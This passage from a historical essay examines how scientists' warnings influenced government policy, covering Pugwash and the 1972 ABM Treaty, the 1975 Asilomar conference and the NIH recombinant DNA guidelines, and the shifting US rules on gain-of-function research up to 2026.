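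Some of what the conferences published displeased officials. In 1964 the organisers announced that a working group at Karlovy Vary, in Czechoslovakia, unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's senior Soviet specialist, told Feld that such statements made the department "extremely dubious about the usefulness of the entire exercise". Feld protested, but at the next conference, in Venice, he took "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than he normally would have, because he felt Washington was testing the group.

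In the same years, the State Department "discreetly" briefed American participants, according to British records that Rubinson found. It sent no official representative so that it could disown any conclusions it disliked. In 1963, the British Foreign Office asked whether the Americans intended to plant official views at an upcoming conference in Dubrovnik.

The meetings could be useful even though governments tried to manage them. Governments rarely brief people unless they think those people's conversations matter. The physicist Alvin Weinberg told Feld in 1965 that the conferences were most useful as "informal sounding boards" for ideas that officials were discussing but had not adopted. On that view, the State Department's interest helped make the channel work. That interest also makes the conferences' influence harder to trace, because a proposal that passed from a conference to a ministry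 may have started in the ministry.

Governments could also use the personal connections for purposes that had little to do with arms control. British Pugwash (2025) recounts how a 1967 meeting attended by Henry Kissinger prepared a secret channel to Ho Chi Minh in North Vietnam through French participants. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, later said it had helped lay the foundation for the Paris peace talks.

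Participants disagreed about what the conferences had achieved. In late 1967 the physicist Richard Garwin judged that they had "accomplished almost nothing", but added that they had educated people, some of them very important. A conference that produces no decision can still change what a future adviser believes, and that kind of influence matters most for the treaty on missile defence.

### How the case against missile defence reached Moscow

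By the early 1960s a number of American specialists had come to think that missile defences were dangerous, even though they protect people and attack nobody. They argued that each superpower held back from attacking because the other could retaliate. If one built interceptors around its cities, the other would fear that its retaliation might no longer get through, and would build more missiles to overwhelm the defence. Extra warheads were likely to cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them, so both sides would spend a great deal and end up no safer. The danger would be worse in a crisis, when each side would have more reason to strike first, because a limited defence works best against an enemy that has already lost most of its missiles.

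Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a version of this argument at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Ruina had recently run the Pentagon agency responsible for research on missile defence, so he was an insider in the strict sense. Later that year the biochemist Paul Doty formed a smaller Soviet-American study group on disarmament, which grew out of Pugwash and let many of the same people continue the discussion.

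The Soviet scientists and their leaders were slow to agree. When McNamara made the case against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin answered angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. By then, Soviet scientists had been hearing the argument for more than three years. A month later Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who had no part in Pugwash at the time, wrote secretly to the party leadership in favour of a joint halt to missile defences. Officials refused his request to publish an article on the subject.

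In 1968 the Soviet government agreed to discuss limits on defensive as well as offensive missiles. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors per site. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, long enough to meet the top level of the outcome scale.

Adler, who studied the American arms control community, called Pugwash a kind of "switchboard" through which people made and kept connections. In his account, American experts developed the theory at home, the US government adopted it as a negotiating position, and the idea then spread to the Soviet Union with help from Pugwash. According to Physics Today's *Arms control physics*, the eventual Soviet acceptance of the argument contributed to the treaty. Using sources that researchers had not used systematically before, Kubbig (1998)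 also found that the conferences were historically important as a forum for communication, but concluded that they had limits.

Sceptics can explain the treaty by state interests, without any persuasion by physicists. In September 1967 the United States announced that it would deploy a missile defence, which gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to want limits on a technology in which it might fall behind. The Soviet Union's own system, around Moscow, was expensive and could not have stopped a large attack. By 1969 the Soviet Union was also close to matching the American missile force, so it could accept limits without locking in an American lead.

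Those interests explain the timing better than the conferences do, because the Soviet position changed soon after the American decision to deploy, not soon after Udaipur. But they do not fully explain the form of the treaty. A government that still believed what Kosygin said at Glassboro could have responded to an American defence by building a larger one. To see a ban on defences as in its interest, it needed some version of the scientists' argument. Soviet officials could have learned that argument from McNamara or from American journals, so Pugwash was probably not essential. The conferences gave Soviet scientists an early start on the argument and several years in which to raise objections without committing their government to anything.

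### Gorbachev, Velikhov and the test site

*Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, makes the fullest case that contacts between Soviet and Western scientists changed Soviet policy. He stressed that an outsider in Washington could reach many officials but had to win over agencies, Congress and the public before anything changed. Few people could reach the leadership in Moscow, but if they did, their advice could quickly become policy because the leadership faced so little organised opposition.

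Yevgeny Velikhov fits this theory. He was a physicist, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an adviser with direct access to Gorbachev, and he knew many American scientists. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, arguing in part that nobody could verify a ban properly.

In May 1986 the Academy signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The agreement allowed American seismologists to set up instruments near the main Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists to do the same near the American site in Nevada. The first American team was at work by July. Parts of the Soviet military objected, and Velikhov used his standing with Gorbachev to get the project through.

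After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to turn off their monitoring instruments during Soviet tests. But the project showed that Moscow would accept foreign scientists and equipment in a region it had long kept closed, something American officials had often doubted. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites in an official joint experiment. A comprehensive test ban treaty followed in 1996, although it has never come into force.

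Pugwash did not run the 1986 project, so the project does not belong among the conferences' achievements. By then Pugwash had many competitors. Feld told an interviewer in 1981 that during the détente of the 1970s the meetings had seemed "less and less interesting, because there were a lot of channels for discussion". At most, Pugwash had helped make such collaboration normal over the previous three decades.

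Some evidence supports that indirect claim. In his closing commentary to the volume edited by Kraft and Sachse, Evangelista points to Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's main foreign policy aide. Chernyaev's first published article was an obituary of Joliot-Curie that mentioned the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, and he later supported Pugwash and related initiatives from inside the Kremlin. Kraft (2018) cites acknowledgements of Pugwash's work by Gorbachev and Kissinger. She thinks Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may have influenced policy directly.

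Praise from retired statesmen is weak evidence, however, since they risk nothing by praising a group that won the Nobel Peace Prize, as Pugwash and Rotblat did in 1995. Haas's worry about advisers is also especially relevant to Velikhov. Gorbachev already wanted to end testing and needed a way to show that he was serious, so he had good reason to listen to a scientist who offered one. Velikhov's access probably explains why American seismologists were in Kazakhstan within a year of the Soviet halt, but it doesn't explain why Gorbachev wanted the halt.

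Historians may never settle how much Pugwash mattered. Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) lists the organisation's private meetings and complicated structure among the obstacles to research. Its leaders also preferred to discuss sensitive matters in person or by telephone. Even Evangelista, who is sympathetic, complained that many chapters in the 2020 volume were "curiously devoid of discussions about the actual impact" of the organisation on war and peace.

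### Pugwash in 2025 and 2026

Pugwash still holds conferences and runs private discussions on nuclear risk. It met in Hiroshima in November 2025, eighty years after the bombing. On June 12, 2026, Pugwash, its Finnish group and a disarmament project at SOAS University of London held a workshop in Stockholm on the effects of nuclear war. Pugwash published the papers in November as *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026). *Remember Your Humanity* (2026), by the physicist Karen Hallberg, Pugwash's secretary general, takes its title from the manifesto's best-known phrase. Other scientists have made similar appeals. Diaz-Maurin (2026) reports in *AI for peace* that Nobel laureates at a Vatican meeting in July 2026 urged world leaders to halt the arms races in nuclear weapons and AI.

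No government has publicly credited any of this with changing its policy. Private discussions could be having effects that will take decades to document, as happened in the 1960s, but the public evidence suggests otherwise. Days before the Hiroshima conference opened, President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons again. In February 2026 New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired.

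## Why did the US government adopt the safety rules proposed at Asilomar in 1975?

Unlike the physicists at the Pugwash conferences, who could not stop a nuclear test, the molecular biologists who met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 ran the experiments that worried them and had already paused the riskiest ones. At the meeting, they agreed on safety rules for restarting the work. The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that paid for most of the work, adopted those rules on an interim basis. NIH could move this fast because the scientists had given it a draft and because it could impose the rules through its grants without asking Congress. The rules did not bind private companies, and Congress never passed a law to change that.

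Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms with enzymes and joining the pieces. They usually insert it into a bacterium, which copies the DNA every time it divides.

### From a telephone call to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned Berg to object. Pollack worried that *E. coli*, the bacterium most laboratories in the field used, might carry tumour genes into the human gut, where it also lives. Berg postponed that part of the experiment, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981, so his account is well informed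 but not neutral.

At a Gordon Conference, an informal research meeting, in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described an enzyme that made DNA easy to splice. Someone called out that they could now combine any DNA. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of the hazards, and got about half an hour on the last morning. Those still present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences.

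Singer and Soll (1973) told the Academy's president, Philip Handler, that some of the new molecules were "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public", and suggested that a committee study the problem. They did not ask anyone to stop work, although the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* traces the moratorium to their meeting. The committee, chaired by Berg, called for the halt. It first met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. Norton Zinder, a member, reportedly said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments.

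Handler did not want the appeal to look like a private letter between scientists, so the group became an official committee of the Academy's research council before publishing it in July. By one account, Stanley Cohen, who had developed the splicing method with Boyer, had asked to join, but Berg turned him down. Cohen feared that the committee would single out his area of research and threatened to write a rival letter. Berg asked him to sign the committee's letter instead, and both Cohen and Boyer did.

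In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. They asked the NIH director to consider setting up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

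Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Time's *Doomsday* found no precedent for it since the physicists' short-lived attempt at secrecy in 1939. The biologists asked for less than the physicists had. They wanted a short pause in a few experiments and had already planned a meeting to decide what came next.

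### How the conference reached agreement

The conference ran from February 24 to 27, 1975. Of the 155 participants, 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 were journalists. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* that they mostly invited people who were doing or planning the research, along with some experts on its hazards. The National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, and the National Science Foundation paid for the meeting. The virologist David Baltimore told the opening session that if the participants could not reach consensus, there was nobody else to turn to.

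On the second day, the participants looked unlikely to reach agreement. A working group on plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA) presented a long and cautious set of rules. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, feared that its recommendations would become law. Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease in Britain, asked which members of the group had handled the organisms that cause them, and few had much experience. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, wanted to end the moratorium without adopting the group's restrictions. Watson had signed the 1974 letter, so Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

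Nobody could say how dangerous the experiments were, and the experiments that might answer the question were often the ones in dispute. So the organisers asked for agreement only that the precautions for an experiment should match its risk, whatever that risk turned out to be. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment based on this principle and listed a few experiments that nobody should attempt yet.

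| Level | Experiments it covers | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess and expect to be slight | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make the organism more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes sprays |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating a harmful organism | Gloves, air pressure that draws air inwards, weakened bacteria and carriers |
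| High | Potentially severe harm | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened organisms |
| Deferred | DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, toxin genes, or more than ten litres of culture that could make harmful products | Do not do the work with existing facilities |

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, made the scheme easier to accept by promoting "biological containment", which meant breeding bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. An escape would then do little harm, and much of the work would not need the few high-security laboratories that existed at the time. One group of scientists designed a safer virus carrier on paper overnight.

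On Wednesday evening a panel of lawyers gave the scientists another reason to agree. Alexander Capron told them that the public and the government would insist on having a say. Roger Dworkin described negligence suits, strict liability and workers' compensation, and suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final word on their experiments. Fredrickson, who did not attend the conference but drew on its tapes and on interviews, thought the session made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had started.

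The organisers wrote a draft overnight, and the participants had until noon on Thursday to accept it. Berg preferred not to take formal votes, but Brenner proposed testing support for the statement that work should go ahead with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Nearly everyone raised a hand. The participants then argued over the details, and one man protested that the organisers had "prostituted" his working group's text. After the first lunch bell, Berg asked for a vote on the whole statement. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen. Cohen objected that he had not seen the final wording.

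The scientists agreed less than the lopsided vote suggests. Anderson explained in 1990 that he voted yes because he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative. The organisers also rewrote the statement after the meeting, taking account of the votes and later written comments. But the dissenters had not persuaded many colleagues that the rules were worse than a continued halt, which was the most likely alternative.

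### Why NIH could say yes so quickly

NIH had already set up the advisory committee that Berg's group requested in 1974. The committee held its first meeting the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. It worked out the details over about a year, and Fredrickson released the final guidelines on June 23, 1976. They had four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

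The link between the warning and the policy is unusually clear because NIH received the scientists' text and adopted it. Nobody has found such direct evidence for Pauling's petition. It is less clear whether NIH would have written similar rules anyway. It had a biohazards committee from 1972, but the committee covered only work inside NIH, and some researchers broke the promises they made to it about handling borrowed viruses. Scientists raised the alarm before any accident or public outcry, so it is hard to see who else would have pressed NIH to act in 1974.

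The 1974 letter would probably have led to some kind of regulation in the United States even without the conference, judging by the response in Britain and France. The British government set up a working party in response to the letter and presented its report to Parliament in January 1975, a month before Asilomar. France's research agency began reviewing grants in the summer of 1974 and imposed a similar moratorium. The conference determined the content and timing of the American rules.

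The scientists' greatest advantage was control over their own work, which Szilard and his fellow petitioners had lacked. In 1974 the biologists could halt their experiments without anyone's permission, and they wanted NIH's help to start again. If NIH had refused, a promising field would have stalled, or each laboratory would have made up its own rules.

NIH could also enforce the guidelines through its grants. It funded most recombinant DNA research, so a scientist who broke the guidelines risked losing funding. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the advisory committee, described a 1980 case in a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, had used recombinant DNA on two patients in Israel and Italy without authorisation. An investigating committee recommended harsh penalties, which Fredrickson accepted. They affected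 Cline's existing grants and his ability to win new ones for three years.

The government also gave up little by agreeing. The military did not want the experiments for a war, and a few months' delay would not have helped any rival country much. The biologists disagreed sharply about the risk, although Haas's theory would lead us to expect a united profession behind a success like this. They had agreed on a procedure for handling the risk, and NIH did not need them to agree on more than that.

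### Cambridge and Congress

The scientists left Asilomar thinking they had calmed the public. But newspapers that had mostly ignored the subject ran scare headlines, Time reported, and Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings on it two months after the meeting. The warning had reached people who had no part in writing the rules and saw no reason to trust them.

In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on experiments at Harvard and MIT. Mayor Alfred Vellucci feared that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". The universities agreed to the council's request to suspend work at the P3 level while a review board of eight citizens studied the question. In February 1977 the council overrode Vellucci and let the work resume, under rules that Time described as only slightly stricter than NIH's. The board, made up of laypeople,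 had examined the scientists' rules and broadly accepted them, which was better evidence of public consent than anything at Asilomar.

Cambridge still alarmed researchers, who feared that every university town would set different rules. In early 1977 many of them asked Congress for a national law, mainly to prevent that. They changed their minds when they saw Kennedy's bill, which would have created a national commission of eleven members, six of them non-biologists, to set safety standards and license laboratories. Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that the commission and its inspectors would cost an estimated $3.6 million in the first year. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, violators could be fined up to $10,000 a day.

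Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, helped lead the opposition. He argued that four years of experiments had produced no case in which inserting foreign DNA made a bacterium more dangerous, and that the bill gave laypeople too much authority. More than two dozen scientific groups backed a common set of principles. They wanted the health department to keep control but delegate most of its authority to local committees on which researchers were well represented. They found the House's version of the bill much more acceptable.

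Harvard lobbied separately for federal rules that would override local ones, including an ordinance in its own city that it wanted to escape. When an amendment weakened the override provision in the House bill, the university withdrew its support, and a committee chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

In September 1977, Berg sent Daniel Nathans, who had also signed the 1974 letter, four drafts of a public letter (Berg 1977). In them he called the original fear about *E. coli* premature and probably unwarranted, and he opposed the rush to legislate. The scientists who had raised the alarm could now reassure Congress. Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill that month, and The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) credited the scientists' campaign for his decision. It also reported that junior faculty members at Harvard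 risked their careers if they objected to senior colleagues' research. The biologist Ursula Goodenough dropped out of the debate because she "didn't want to lay my head on this particular block".

The bills failed for reasons besides lobbying. In a memorandum titled *The Recombinant DNA Act*, House subcommittee aide Zimmerman blamed both misunderstandings among scientists and a flood of amendments on small procedural points. His subcommittee then proposed a simple two-year law that would apply NIH's safety standards to everyone, with a $5,000 civil penalty. Fredrickson personally endorsed it as the most promising solution yet. Universities and environmental groups kept fighting over whether it should override local rules, and Congress did not pass it or any of the at least twelve other bills introduced between 1976 and 1979.

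### Relaxing the rules

Experts on infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and dismissed the idea that K-12, the feeble laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could easily become a dangerous germ. NIH's revised guidelines, which took effect in January 1979, relaxed the precautions for work with *E. coli* and gave more responsibility to researchers' own institutions. NIH relaxed its rules much faster in the early 1980s. By about 1982, in Walters's view, the advisory committee had essentially finished the task that the scientists at Asilomar had foreseen for it.

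Some of the people who had asked for caution grew impatient sooner. By the start of 1979, Singer worried that the committee was turning into a "ponderous" regulator. In 1980 and 1981, several of the Asilomar organisers supported proposals to abolish it and make the guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson kept the committee but loosened the rules further. Later disputes over pathogen research also led to moratoria, but reassuring evidence did not accumulate as steadily.

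Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA, so the warning may have been a false alarm. Walters estimated that Asilomar and the NIH committee together set the field back by two or three years at most. He defended the delay because scientists in 1975 had no firm basis for estimating the danger. Fredrickson wrote in the preface to his memoir that the restrictions had hampered the experiments needed to measure the risk. The restrictions may therefore have lasted longer than better-designed rules would have. Walters thought the main fault of the 1976 guidelines was the lack of a clear procedure for revising them, so a proposal to relax a rule could look like an attempt to break it.

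The guidelines nevertheless reach the top of the outcome scale because they lasted. In 1990 the advisory committee was still meeting, and NIH's definition of recombinant DNA had not changed since 1976. Officials had relaxed the guidelines as evidence came in, and the stricter laws that Congress considered never took effect.

### What the organisers left out

The organisers limited the agenda to safety. GMWatch (2025), a group critical of genetic engineering, quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who observed that they had excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, and had dealt with "the means, not the ends". Inf'OGM (2025) reports that Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who took part, complained in 1975 that nobody had explicitly considered the wider social and ethical implications, including the eventual engineering of human beings.

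The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible. The scientists barely agreed on how to handle plasmids in three and a half days, and they would not have agreed on whether to genetically engineer people. NIH could also write rules about gloves and airlocks far more easily than rules about altering the human species. But nobody at Asilomar arranged a later meeting on the subjects the conference had left out, and biological weapons were a serious omission. An international treaty banning them came into force a month after the conference, and the Soviet Union, which had sent five scientists to Asilomar, secretly violated it for years.

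The public was also absent. On the third morning, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists that included the Harvard geneticist Jonathan Beckwith. The signers did not think molecular biologists could regulate this work wisely on their own, and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The title of Dworkin (1978), *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, expresses the contradiction in an expert town meeting, since a town's citizens can normally attend its meetings.

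Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, criticised how the organisers had chosen participants, made decisions and handled dissent. According to Fredrickson's summary, Krimsky proposed that the organisers could have sought nominations from health organisations, recruited environmental experts and invited groups concerned with workers' safety. Krimsky admitted that a more open meeting might have lost control of the issues. Judging by Cambridge, that risk was smaller than the organisers might have feared, although citizens there had months to study the question and finished guidelines to react to.

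NIH later opened up the process. Its committee met in public and published a large record of its work. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, had Fredrickson add lay members and a lay chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton. Fredrickson had doubted that laypeople could follow the science, but he came to support the change because it reduced the political conflict. These changes did not address the biochemist Erwin Chargaff's objection that an agency should not regulate research it also paid for. Walters agreed there were good theoretical arguments for separating the two jobs, though he thought the arrangement had worked reasonably well.

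In practice, the largest gap in the guidelines' coverage was industry. The National Library of Medicine credits federal agencies with compelling the few private laboratories in the field to follow the guidelines, but Zimmerman's memorandum makes that doubtful, because in early 1978 he was still looking for a legal way to enforce them outside NIH-funded work. Drug companies told reporters in 1977 that they were complying voluntarily, according to a trade report attached to a letter from Fornell (1977). Companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly later chose to submit proposals to the NIH committee. They may well have been careful, but NIH had no grants to withhold if they were not.

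The historian Susan Wright thought scientists had caused the legislation to fail. In *Molecular Politics* she called her chapter on the bills "Derailing Legislation" and treated biomedical research as an "affected industry", much like any other business that lobbies against regulation. She also wrote of a "politics of risk assessment" at Falmouth and similar meetings. The record of 1977 supports her on the lobbying. Scientists with an interest in lighter rules used their expertise on the risk and their good access to Congress to argue for them.

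It is less certain whether self-regulation prevented a law. The guidelines controlled most of the research, which must have made it easier for Congress to do nothing. But the conference also put the subject in the newspapers and involved Congress. Zimmerman insisted that every serious proposal would have used NIH's safety standards anyway, although Kennedy's commission could later have changed them. The main loss without a law was probably enforceable protection for people who worked in private laboratories or lived near them.

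Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's legacy lies less in any rule than in the idea that scientists should govern themselves and so keep the public's trust. In Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy*, he, Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha called the idealised version "Asilomar-in-memory" and warned against copying it for gene editing. The history supports their warning, because self-regulation alone did not win the public's trust in the 1970s. It also took the involvement of a city council and a cabinet secretary, and several years of public argument. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, judged the result more favourably, but concluded that the country had "stumbled into" a process that allowed both progress and public scrutiny.

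### Asilomar again, fifty years later

In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy brought 300 people from six continents to the same conference centre for a meeting called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology" (*If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Los Angeles Review of Books). Their agenda included much of what the 1975 organisers had left out. Participants discussed biological weapons, synthetic cells, releasing engineered organisms into the environment, and combining biotechnology with AI.

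Groups drafted separate appeals, which the organisers called "entreaties", rather than trying to agree on a single statement. Participants then decided which ones to sign. An appeal needed 30 names, or about a tenth of those present, to be published, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. The subjects included mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. One text, *A Statement of Shared Stewardship* (Lee, Chen and Kong, 2025), came from a workshop on Indigenous biotechnologies.

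Despite the wider guest list, civil society groups and some academics published an open statement during the meeting that challenged the democratic legitimacy of any policy proposals it might produce. They argued that scientists must not regulate themselves, according to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025). The low threshold partly addresses their objection, because an entreaty that nine-tenths of the participants did not sign can hardly be taken as scientists' collective judgment. But it also gives governments much less reason to adopt such an entreaty.

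In 1975 the participants proposed one set of rules, and one agency could impose it on nearly everyone in the field. By 1995, according to NIH figures that Walters cites, American industry was spending $18.6 billion a year on health research and the federal government $13.4 billion. If an agency then made an appeal from scientists a condition of its grants, much of the research would not be covered.

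## Why have warnings about dangerous biological research produced rules that keep changing?

NIH could relax its gene-splicing rules after Asilomar because years of experiments produced reassuring evidence. No comparable evidence has settled the argument over research that makes dangerous pathogens more dangerous, because the accident critics fear would be so rare that a decade without one proves little. Scientists have openly disagreed about the work since 2011, and the US government has rewritten its rules whenever a paper, an accident or a pandemic gave one side the advantage. Nearly all of these rules have been conditions on federal research money, and a president can change those conditions without Congress.

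| Date | What the US government did | What had prompted it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | Created a biosecurity advisory board | Anthrax letters and the Fink report | Could advise but not forbid |
| March 2012 | Required agencies to review work on 15 agents and toxins | Bird flu experiments | Still in use in spring 2025 |
| October 2014 | Paused funding for some influenza, SARS and MERS experiments | Laboratory accidents and scientists' appeals | Lifted in December 2017 |
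| December 2017 | Had the health department review the riskiest projects | End of the pause | Reviewed only a handful of projects |
| May 2024 | Widened and merged the reviews | COVID-19 | Overtaken a day before it was due to take effect |
| May 2025 | Suspended funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research | A new administration | Suspension still in force in November 2026 |
| July 2026 | Banned that funding | The 2025 order | NIH guidance still missing in late November 2026 |

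### The Fink report

In early 2001, Australian scientists working on pest control reported that they had accidentally made a mouse virus much deadlier. Later that year, someone posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. In July 2002, a team at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that it had assembled poliovirus from scratch. Several members of Congress then backed a resolution criticising the journal that had published the polio paper.

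The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, had meanwhile asked a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink to study the problem. The Fink report, published in 2004, dealt with dual-use research, which has legitimate aims but could also help someone cause serious harm. It listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more contagious. The committee wanted these experiments reviewed in advance rather than banned. It proposed that the local biosafety committees that already oversaw recombinant DNA research do the reviews, and that a new National Science Advisory Board for Biodefense guide the system.

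In March 2004 the government announced a National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. Officials had changed only one word of the name the report proposed, which is good evidence that they were using the report, but they had adopted the easiest part of it. The board could not stop an experiment or a publication, and it normally saw only what the government sent it. In 2007 it proposed a framework for reviewing dual-use research at universities, but officials did not adopt one for another five years, so no dual-use review was in place to catch the next controversial experiments before they started.

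### The bird flu dispute of 2011 to 2013

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, prepared papers on laboratory versions that could pass between mammals. NIH had funded both projects. The researchers wanted to know whether H5N1 could ever cause a human pandemic, and which changes health agencies should look for in samples from birds.

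In December 2011 the advisory board unanimously recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but withhold the details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never given such advice before. The government passed the recommendation on but had no power to enforce it, since the research was unclassified.

On January 20, 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop this kind of experiment for 60 days. Like Berg's group in 1974, they could halt the work themselves. But while Berg's group had doubted that its experiments were safe, the influenza researchers mostly thought theirs were safe and important, and wanted time to explain why.

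The World Health Organization held a meeting on the papers in Geneva that February. Most of the 22 participants were influenza specialists or public health officials, and both Fouchier and Kawaoka attended. The participants favoured continuing the voluntary halt and publishing the papers in full after a delay. Nobody had a workable way to give the details only to those who needed them, and the countries that supplied virus samples expected to see the results of research on them.

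The US government then asked its board to reconsider. The board met on March 29 and 30, read revised papers, heard from both scientists and received a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier had persuaded some members that his virus was less dangerous than early reports suggested. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted against, complained to NIH that the agency had arranged the meeting to get the answer it wanted. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

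On the first day of that meeting, the government also issued its first policy on dual-use research. It required federal agencies to check the projects they funded for work that involved any of 15 dangerous agents and toxins and might have one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility. The dispute almost certainly caused the policy, because the board had made its own proposal five years earlier and the government had not acted on it. This fits Kingdon's account well, since the solution existed before the problem drew attention. The government acted on that proposal even though the board lost on publication, the question it had been asked to consider.

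The researchers ended their voluntary halt in January 2013, after about a year, which was six times as long as planned. The halt had given officials time to write rules, but it had not changed the researchers' minds about whether to do the work. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that on February 21 the US government released two more documents on research with H5N1 and other pathogens. One set conditions for funding experiments like Fouchier's, and the other was a draft of the duties universities would have.

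### Did the accidents or the letters cause the 2014 pause?

Three accidents came to light in the summer of 2014, though nobody fell ill. In June the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. On July 1, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Ten days later the CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had contaminated a sample of milder influenza with H5N1 and sent it to another government laboratory.

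The Cambridge Working Group published its statement on July 14. Its 18 founders had met at Harvard and included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the molecular biologist Richard Ebright. They called on researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had credibly quantified the risks and benefits and compared the work with safer alternatives. They cited the three accidents and suggested a modern version of Asilomar as a starting point. Hundreds of scientists eventually signed.

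Most of the founders did not run the experiments they wanted to stop. Some researchers who did run them joined other microbiologists in a rival group, Scientists for Science, which published its own statement later that month. Its organisers, including the virologist Vincent Racaniello, argued that trained people working under existing rules could study dangerous pathogens safely, and that nobody could prepare for new diseases without such studies.

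The two sides disagreed about the size of the risk. In late 2014 Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied with an estimate for his own laboratory that implied less than one pandemic every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby had started from accident records at many laboratories, while Fouchier multiplied the small chances that each of his laboratory's precautions would fail. That method produces very small numbers if the precautions fail independently, but a careless or badly trained worker could defeat several at once. Fouchier could fairly object that average laboratories were a poor guide to the risk at his own.

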